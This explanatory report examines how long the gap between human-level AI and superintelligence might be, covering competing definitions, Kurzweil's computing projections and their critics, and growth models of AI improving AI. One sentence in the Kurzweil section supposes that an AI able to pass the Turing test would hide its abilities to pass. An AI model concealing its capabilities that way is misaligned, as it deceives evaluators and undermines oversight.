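# From human-level AI to superintelligence: how long the gap would be, and whether superhuman intelligence would be godlike

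## What AGI, superintelligence and the gap between them mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of those tasks. The gap is the calendar time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. Writers on the future of AI often conflate the claim that this gap would be short with the claim that superintelligence would have something like a god's knowledge and power.

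The claim of a short gap goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good's machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this as the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion". David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts the argument, whose conclusion he states as the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. These arguments concern how intelligent machines would become and how soon, and what the machines could then discover or do in the world is a separate question.

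How long the gap lasts and how powerful superintelligence would be are separate questions. The gap might last six months and end in AI that outthinks every research institute on Earth but still has to wait years for the results of a clinical trial. Or it might last eighty years and end in AI with powers that people could hardly distinguish from a god's. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper published in June 2026 and since revised, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues treat the two questions separately. They cannot rule out that progress keeps accelerating after AGI, but they also hold that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

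### Where the definitions put the bar

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from dealing with other people and judging wisely to doing original science. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom granted that these can do things no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects and that they do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in almost every field that matters to people. Neither definition quantifies "much" or "greatly".

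The forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI development published in April 2025, needed numbers because they wanted to run simulations. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, split the path into four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's top coder. The company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, on 5% of its computing budget.
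- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole job of the best human AI researcher.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human at AI research.
- Artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

They replaced "vastly" with a ratio: the AI must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. They measured research skill on a logarithmic scale, so if a top researcher is worth four median ones, the AI must be worth sixteen top researchers.

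The AI Futures Project's later model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), keeps the same ratio but measures it on a different scale. It ranks the AI within an imagined, unlimited population of trained people and converts the rank into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the best person in a field is one in 30,000, or about four standard deviations above the median, superintelligence is twelve above it, a level that the bell curve assigns to fewer than one person in 10³². No real population is large enough to check that figure. The model also requires that, with three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, a superintelligence could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at that level. A lower milestone, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", only has to do the same jobs as well as the top experts. The AI Futures Project has "basically" abandoned the term AGI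 in favour of these narrower ones.

Genewein and colleagues keep the term AGI and set a low bar for it, requiring only the performance of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their bar for ASI is much higher than Bostrom's because they measure it against organisations. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts can use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in principle match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. A machine that beat every living scientist individually but lost to a well-run institute of twenty thousand would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but not by theirs.

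### One history, several gaps

The effect on the gap is easiest to see in an invented history where the machines and dates stay fixed and only the labels change.

| Year | What the best AI can do | Milestone it meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person | AGI for Genewein and colleagues |
| 4 | Virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as the top experts | Top-human-expert-dominating AI for the AI Futures Project |
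| 4½ | Practically everything much better than the best individual | Superintelligence for Bostrom |
| 7 | Stands twice as far above the best person as that person does above the median professional | ASI for the AI Futures Project |
| 13 | Outperforms tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | ASI for Genewein and colleagues |

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence, because they define the terms differently. The gap is six months if AGI means AI that matches the top experts and superintelligence is defined as Bostrom defines it. It is four and a half years if AGI instead means AI that matches the median person, and thirteen years on DeepMind's definitions.

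The six-month gap is also less remarkable than it sounds, because the two definitions behind it are so close. AI that equals the top expert in every field needs only a clear further lead to count as superintelligent, so the claim that "AGI will soon be followed by superintelligence" is nearly true by definition, whereas under DeepMind's definitions it is a bold forecast. Genewein and colleagues also considered an even stricter test, on which a system counts as ASI when a large group of people working with it would add practically nothing to its performance. They set this test aside, partly because it might put the bar much higher. In the invented history, it would add more years to the gap.

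### Uneven abilities

Real systems improve faster at some tasks than at others, which the table does not show. Genewein and colleagues cite cases in which AI moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They also list learning continually from experience, very long tasks and robust planning as practical weaknesses of today's models. They conclude that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. On those tasks, AI will have gone from human to superhuman level before the gap between AGI and superintelligence begins.

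An AI's weakest abilities, then, delay the point at which it counts as AGI, and the length of the delay depends on how many of them the definition includes. If AGI means median performance at *most* tasks, it arrives early, with a long way still to go to superintelligence. If it means median performance at *every* task, it arrives only when the AI's weakest skill reaches that level, and by then its other skills may be far beyond any person's. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for something similar in their own series of milestones. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, reasoning that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest to automate.

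People who look at the same systems therefore disagree about the starting date. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI could arrive within four years, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). When an interviewer asked Benjamin Larsen, who leads a council on AGI at the World Economic Forum, whether current chatbots were already general intelligence to some degree, he replied, "You could say to some degree it is".

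Survey answers depend even more on the wording. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date would be 69 years later. The respondents seem to have been reacting to the wording more than estimating when each event would happen, so a gap to superintelligence calculated from either date would be unreliable too.

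### Intelligence as average performance

A system that is far better than people at finding software flaws and worse than them at planning has no obvious overall level. One way to give it a level is to average its performance over tasks. The most general version of that idea comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote the DeepMind paper. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed definitions from psychologists and other experts and reduced them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. Chess and a game of guessing coin tosses are both environments.

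Their score covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and the sum runs over all the environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

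Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, does very badly on this score because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, since it learns simple regularities in almost any environment.

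Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally. They use it to picture a continuum, with AGI some way along and ASI well beyond that, so they accept rough boundaries.

The weights can also be challenged. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the formula. The choice of weights matters especially for systems with uneven abilities, because different weights can reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths. An employer's weights would be very different from Legg and Hutter's.

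### Whether there is a quantity to measure

A more basic objection is that intelligence does not come in amounts at all. In his December 2026 essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the writer Mike Brock makes this case with a test from the psychologist Joel Michell. Instances of a quantity can be put in order and also added together, as two one-metre lengths make two metres. IQ scores can only be put in order. They show where a person stands within a reference group, they have no zero, and someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock compares them with the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard as corundum.

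Brock regards Charles Spearman's 1904 finding as the serious reply. Children who scored high on one kind of mental test usually scored high on the others, which suggested to Spearman that a common function lay behind them all. But a correlation among children is weak evidence about machines, whose abilities have so far been uneven in ways that people's are not. *Machine Psychometrics*, a May 2026 paper, offers a description that fits machines better, treating intelligence as a space with many dimensions in which a crow, a child, a human expert and a language model each occupy a different region.

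If that is right, Thorstad's phrase "orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no clear meaning as it stands. The forecasts can do without it, because they depend mostly on performance on tasks. If intelligence has many dimensions, it may make no sense to ask whether a crow is more intelligent than a chess computer. But a system that does better than the best person on practically every task is ahead on any weighting of the tasks that does not rest on the few exceptions. Bostrom's definition requires no more than that, and DeepMind's can likewise be stated in numbers of experts, years and problems solved. Legg and Hutter also appealed to performance when critics asked whether a machine could score well without really being intelligent, for instance by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table. They replied that what matters in practice is "how well something works".

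The reply is weaker when a forecast depends on distances between levels of skill. The rule that superintelligence must stand "twice as far" above the best human means different things on a logarithmic scale of skill and on a bell curve, and the same forecasters have used both. Claims about acceleration also depend on the scale. If a machine's score doubles every year, the logarithm of that score rises in a straight line, although the machine is the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that whether intelligence is growing faster than exponentially often depends on the measure chosen. Whether it is heading for a singularity, in the mathematical sense of reaching infinity in finite time, depends much less on the measure. However, the paper warns against judging this by one popular measure, the length of task that an AI system can complete, because it can go to infinity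 while other measures do not.

Partly for this reason, many forecasts start from effective compute, an input that is easier to measure. Effective compute is the amount of computation available multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has recently grown about tenfold a year.

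Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build AI that is better still. It could raise effective compute through better algorithms and, more slowly, through better chips. If this feedback is strong enough to keep progress speeding up, the result is an intelligence explosion, but progress could also slow as further improvements become harder to find.

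## Kurzweil's projections and their modern successors

In 1999, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil used the falling price of computation to predict that AI would pass for human in conversation by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that what he calls the Singularity would come in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). Recent forecasts draw on more trends and better data, but many still use his method of projecting the growth of computation and then estimating what AI will be able to do with it.

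### From cheaper computing to 2045

Kurzweil's argument starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of computers helps engineers design the next, so the better computers get, the faster they improve. In *The Singularity is Near Appendix* he reduces this to a small model. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to the power available:

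V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so V grows as e^(abt)

The model produces exponential growth only because it makes power proportional to knowledge. If power rose with the square root of knowledge instead, it would grow linearly over time.

Kurzweil also expected the rate of growth to rise, because success attracts money. Computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005. He wrote in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* that computer speed per unit of cost had already gone from doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950 to doubling every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the article.

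Kurzweil's best example of why experts underestimate such trends is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. But if output doubles every year, the total reaches the whole genome in the fourteenth year. The Human Genome Project announced completion in 2003.

The next step is to compare computers with brains. In 2005 Kurzweil put the human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructed the rest of the calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015):

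- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, so it adds 10²⁶ calculations per second every year.
- That equals the combined capacity of all living human brains, if there are about ten billion of them.
- In the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. The capacity added each year is then a billion times that of all human brains, and Kurzweil puts the Singularity there.

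AI Impacts found it unclear why a billion should be the threshold, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already transform human life. The dates also seem to depend little on Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power. He has since cut that estimate a hundredfold, to 10¹⁴, without changing either date, though the cut equals almost seven doublings of computing power.

Human-level AI also needs software, and in 2005 Kurzweil expected it to come from neuroscience. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, so he forecast effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges conversing with it by text could not tell it from a person.

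Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity 16 years later, in 2045. By the Singularity he means a merger of people and machines, in which devices in the brain connect it to "virtual neurons" in the cloud, rather than the first superintelligence. According to the cover of his 2024 book, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s, which would make the gap one to ten years rather than months. Some of that progress would come before 2029, since Kurzweil expects an AI able to pass the Turing test to be so far beyond the best humans in most fields that it would have to hide its abilities to pass.

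In both books, Kurzweil predicts growth rates that stay finite, and he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too large for people to comprehend with their present intelligence.

### What the 2045 date requires

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, quotes him as expecting people to "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045. His 2024 book puts the increase in the millions. Doubling every year from 2029 to 2045 gives a factor of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, which is well short of a million and about 15,000 times smaller than a billion.

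The hardware calculation from 2005 has a similar shortfall. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 takes thirty doublings. If the increase starts in 2031, it requires a doubling every five or six months, so the calculation works only if growth accelerates a great deal.

Growth in computing power per dollar has slowed so far. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is 13 or 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which is also the current rate he gives. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 260,000. At one doubling every 16 months, the thirty doublings would take forty years and end in the early 2070s.

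The merger also requires more than cheaper computing. Somebody has to build a connection between brains and computers that carries far more information than present implants, show that it is safe, and persuade people to have it installed. Even then, a millionfold increase in computation would produce a millionfold increase in intelligence only if intelligence rose in proportion to computation.

### Three growth rates instead of one

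The modern version of the projection adds investment and algorithmic progress to the original hardware trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate effective compute from three trends: computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade, and algorithms have improved about threefold a year.

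The evidence on algorithms comes from measuring how much computation later programs needed to match earlier ones such as AlexNet, which made a breakthrough in recognising images in 2012. Most of the savings came from many small changes, and only a few came from breakthroughs. One recent estimate of the savings for modern models is higher, at about sixfold a year.

Multiplying the three rates gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. The table shows how much the growth depends on the rate, assuming each rate stays constant.

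| Growth per year | What is growing | After 10 years | From 2029 to 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Computation per dollar, on the long-run trend | 58× | 660× |
| 1.7× | Computation per dollar, doubling every 16 months | 180× | 4,096× |
| 2× | Computation per dollar, doubling every year | 1,024× | 65,536× |
| 4× | Hardware and algorithms, rounded down | 1 million× | 4.3 billion× |
| 10× | Hardware, algorithms and investment | 10 billion× | 10¹⁶× |

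The price of computation, the trend Kurzweil chose, is the slowest of the three. It accounts for only about a sixth of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, while better algorithms account for almost half. Including algorithms makes his billionfold increase by 2045 arithmetically possible without any growth in spending, but that increase would be in effective compute, which does not measure intelligence.

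Growth in investment is less likely to last than progress in hardware and algorithms. If spending grew 2.5 times a year, it would be almost 10,000 times as high after a decade. Starting from $100 billion a year on hardware, it would reach more than $900 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens without that growth. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. At a factor of four, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

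MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a higher estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They include improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason at greater length, and cite an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic that these contribute another threefold gain a year. Progress in the best models would then be equivalent to multiplying training computation by more than thirty every year.

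### What more computation buys

None of these figures measures ability, and the step from computation to ability is the weakest in the projection. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes. At one, ability grows in proportion to effective compute, so it also grows exponentially. At the other, each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, so tenfold annual growth in computation produces the same gain every year.

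Over 16 years, ability rises by a factor of 10¹⁶ in the proportional case. If ability rose with the tenth root of effective compute, an invented middle case, the factor would be about 40. In the slow case, ability increases by 16 equal steps instead of multiplying.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute as training GPT-2 about four years earlier. In that time, the best models went from producing barely coherent text to giving fluent answers that drew on more general knowledge than any living person has. In the slow case, 16 years of tenfold annual growth would bring roughly three more improvements of that size. An AI that was three such improvements beyond the human level might well be superintelligent by any of the usual definitions, but calling it 10¹⁶ times as intelligent would be misleading.

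Some evidence counts against the slow case. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the performance of models of different sizes, have accurately predicted the gains from extra computation over a limited range. Genewein and colleagues also cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that progress on many benchmarks has recently sped up. But a benchmark has a maximum score, so scores must eventually level off, and simple scaling laws have sometimes failed.

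Developers can also use extra computation without making any single system more capable, for example by running more copies of it. Ten-billion-fold growth in computation would let them run ten billion copies of a present-day model for each one running now, which is more than the number of people on Earth. The copies would supply a great deal of labour, but whether they could do together what none of them can do alone depends on how well they divide up the work.

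### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published the best-known criticism of Kurzweil's timeline, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, in MIT Technology Review. Their objection concerned software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, their premises were that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought success by 2045 was unlikely.

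Allen and Greaves based much of their case on what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Progress therefore gets harder just when Kurzweil's projections require it to accelerate. They added that breakthroughs in fields such as neuroscience do not arrive on schedule, and that new theories sometimes force researchers to reopen questions they had thought settled.

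Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, objected that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer such criticisms. His main answer on complexity is that the brain's design is simpler than the brain itself. *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, a collection of such replies, puts the information in the human genome at only thirty to one hundred million bytes. That is far too little to specify the brain's hundred trillion connections one by one, so much of the brain must come from repeated patterns and learning.

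The reply shows that the brain has a short recipe, but what that recipe produces can still be very hard to understand. Fifteen years later, neuroscientists are far from the detailed understanding of every brain region that Kurzweil had expected by 2025, so Allen and Greaves were closer to the truth about the difficulty of neuroscience.

AI advanced anyway, because developers took the third route and built systems from scratch. They trained large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data without first working out how people think. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil says one of the key advantages of this approach is that it "allows you to solve problems without understanding them". He credits hardware for its success. Computing power per dollar grew about 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, which made networks with many layers practical decades after researchers thought of them. So he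 was right about the importance of hardware but wrong about where the software would come from. A complexity brake could still slow AI research itself if better algorithms become harder to find.

### Exponentials and S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis raised a more general objection, and he did so as someone whose data Kurzweil had used. The 2005 book plots fifteen lists of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, to show that the intervals between them keep shrinking. Modis had merged the overlapping entries into 28 clusters. But he argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

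dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Here x is the quantity that grows, r its initial growth rate and K its ceiling. When x is 1% of the ceiling, it still grows at 99% of the initial rate, so growth up to that point is almost exactly exponential. A quantity that starts out doubling every year goes from 1% of the ceiling to half of it in less than seven years, and by then its growth rate has halved. A ceiling is therefore hard to detect from a long record of exponential growth.

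One weakness of the lists of events is that people know more about the recent past and find it more important, so almost any list they compile will get denser towards the present. Similarly, *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that Kurzweil picked technologies whose trends fitted his law and left out others that did not.

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves. He claims that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits, so the exponential trend continues across a series of S-curves. Computation per dollar was already improving with electromechanical machines in the 1880s, long before transistors, and he expects it to keep improving after transistors reach their physical limits.

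Processor speed illustrates both sides of the dispute. Kurzweil put the speed of then-current chips at a few billion cycles per second in 2005 and at several billion in his 2024 book. A projection based on the earlier rise in clock speeds would have been badly wrong. Yet computation per dollar kept growing, because manufacturers built chips that do more calculations at once.

Kurzweil also expects a ceiling, but an extremely distant one, reached only when intelligence has made nearly optimal use of the surrounding matter and energy for computation. The gap between AGI and superintelligence depends more on the height of the ceiling than on whether the curve is S-shaped. If progress levelled off at human performance, superintelligence would never arrive, but a ceiling a thousand times higher might not delay it at all. Genewein and colleagues expect growth in finite systems to become S-shaped,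 but they say nobody knows where the slowdown would begin once AI automates AI research.

### Kurzweil's record and the 2029 date

Kurzweil's reputation for accurate forecasts rests partly on his own grading. According to *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he claims that 86% of 147 predictions came true. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, asked volunteers to judge the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book. Their verdicts on the 2009 predictions were split about evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong divided the 2019 predictions into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated more than half of them plainly false.

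Such scores depend on how the scorer divides a passage into predictions, how generously the judges read them and whether easy ones count as much as hard ones. The kinds of prediction that failed are more informative. In 2005 Kurzweil expected factories based on nanotechnology to be able to make almost any physical product in the 2020s, but no such factories exist. He also recalled that at a 2003 conference James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted drugs within fifty years that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten years, because blocking a single gene already had that effect in mice. No such drug was available to patients ten years later.

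Kurzweil's predictions have been more accurate for computing and AI, where progress does not depend on clinical trials or new kinds of factory. He notes that a 2018 survey of experts gave a combined forecast of about 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, and it later fell as low as 2026. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that Kurzweil is standing by his prediction of 2029.

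As of late 2026, 2029 is no longer an unusual date for AGI. Demis Hassabis gave a similar estimate in May, when he said AGI could arrive within four years. Genewein and colleagues list, among other achievements, an AI-built proof that the equations for the flow of a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time. If AGI means matching the median person at most cognitive tasks, it may even arrive before 2029.

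Kurzweil has set himself a harder test, however. His bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor uses stricter rules than most versions of the Turing test, and *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. Whether that comes true depends on how far AI improves at the skills where it is still weakest.

Even if AI reaches human level in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, that would also be only weak evidence for his 2045 prediction. AI can reach human level before anyone finds a way to connect it to the brain, and Kurzweil's forecasts about medicine and nanotechnology have been much less reliable than those about computers.

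## How AI that improves AI could shorten the gap

Kurzweil-style projections extrapolate the pace of AI research from past trends. If AI takes over that research, the pace will depend on how good the AI is, and each improvement could bring the next one sooner. This feedback is the main argument for a gap of months or years rather than decades.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has two premises: an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is one of those activities. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought somebody would probably build one before 2000, using a very large artificial neural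 network.

Good's argument does not settle how long the gap would be, because his explosion begins with a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, which is already superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. His only remark on the gap itself was about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price, but he did not explain why that would be enough.

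Chalmers's version covers the missing stage. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
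4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step of the argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. By "soon after" he means within decades. The gap spans premises 2 and 3, so it could last several decades and the argument could still be sound.

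To support premise 2, Chalmers argues that people will create AI by a method they can extend. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but can't be extended, because getting better at reproducing doesn't produce cleverer babies. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has a similar limit, since a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. Today's developers use machine learning, which they can extend by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer.

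Premise 3 rests on a chain of machines, each of which builds the next. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creators, and each machine builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the total increase after 25 generations is more than tenfold. This requires increases in intelligence to bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If a 10% gain leads only to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the total increase never exceeds about 21%, however long the chain continues.

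Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle that could arise within the chain itself. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing's designs led to the computer, for example, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. But Turing worked in a new field with easy discoveries still to make, so his example is weak evidence about the twentieth generation of a technology.

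The argument can also be made with a single ability, such as programming, instead of a general measure of intelligence, as long as that ability helps a system create others with more of it. This version leaves open whether skill in science or politics would rise along with programming.

### One trip round the loop

Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips, and AI can do all the work of its researchers. The AI thinks of changes to the training method, writes the code and runs the experiments. One change halves the computation the AI needs to do a given amount of research. The same chips can now do the work of twice as many researchers, who all look for the next improvement. If the next halving takes less than twice as much work to find, it arrives sooner than the last one, as long as doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research.

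Weaker versions of the loop already exist, with people still doing much of the work. Genewein and colleagues cite software that searches for better neural network designs, tunes the settings of training runs or helps engineers design chips. They divide self-improvement into three kinds, by analogy with the ways human abilities have grown.

Improvement through code and design, such as better algorithms, network structures and chips, corresponds to genetic evolution. It determines how much ability a system can get from a given amount of data and computation. Because an AI can edit its own code immediately, while human genes take many generations to change, this kind of improvement could matter much more for AI than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

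Improvement through data corresponds to culture. An AI uses computation to produce a proof, a tool or a worked solution, and later systems apply the result or train on it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, became superhuman at chess and Go by training on its own games, with no change to its basic design. The rules of a game determine who has won, so AlphaZero always had reliable feedback. Most research has no such test, and Genewein and colleagues regard the difficulty of evaluating results as one of the most likely reasons self-improvement might stall.

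The third kind comes from division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources for the same work, which frees resources to support a larger group with more specialists. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, however many physics books he owned. Today's groups of AI agents are often copies of one general model, each with different instructions. They gain mostly from working in parallel, and it is unclear how much more they would gain from real specialisation.

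### When progress speeds up

Economists model technological progress with an equation that also fits the loop:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of AI technology, for instance the amount of research that a given amount of computation can do.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is research capacity, meaning the amount of research under way at a given time.
- δ (delta) is a constant that converts research into progress.
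- λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β (beta) is greater than 0 and measures how much harder improvements become to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If a fixed human staff does the research, R stays the same, and each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. A company can then sustain exponential progress only by hiring more and more researchers.

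AI researchers change this because R rises with A. Let R = c · A^η, where c is a constant and η (eta) measures how strongly better technology raises research capacity. If doubling A simply doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, η is 1. Substituting for R gives:

g = δ · c^λ · A^(λη − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λη is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns parameter, defined as r = λη/β, is greater than 1. In that case, better AI adds research capacity faster than improvements get harder to find.

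In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a version of this model with a fixed supply of chips. They put their equivalent of η at about 0.5, because research also needs computation for experiments. They describe r as the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, which researchers can estimate from past data.

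At r = 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. Below 1, A keeps rising but the growth rate falls. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means the growth rate keeps rising and A becomes infinite at a finite date in the equation. The equation can be useful even if A never becomes infinite, because a hyperbola can describe a long stretch of real progress before some limit slows it.

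Each doubling of A takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before. The table shows an invented case in which β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | Months at r = 0.7 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
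| Sixth | 33.9 | 12.0 | 2.1 |
| Total for a 64-fold rise | 129 | 72 | 36 |

At r = 1.5, all the later doublings together would take another five months, and A would become infinite in month 41. At r = 0.7, the seventh doubling alone would take about three and a half years.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but β also affects how sharply. Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions imply a β of 0.25. With that β and r still at 1.5, each doubling takes about 92% as long as the last, and six doublings take 59 months instead of 36. So even with r above 1, progress could accelerate so gently that it would make little difference for years.

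### The length of each cycle

AI improves in steps, not continuously as the equation assumes. A person or an AI has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the next cycle can benefit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

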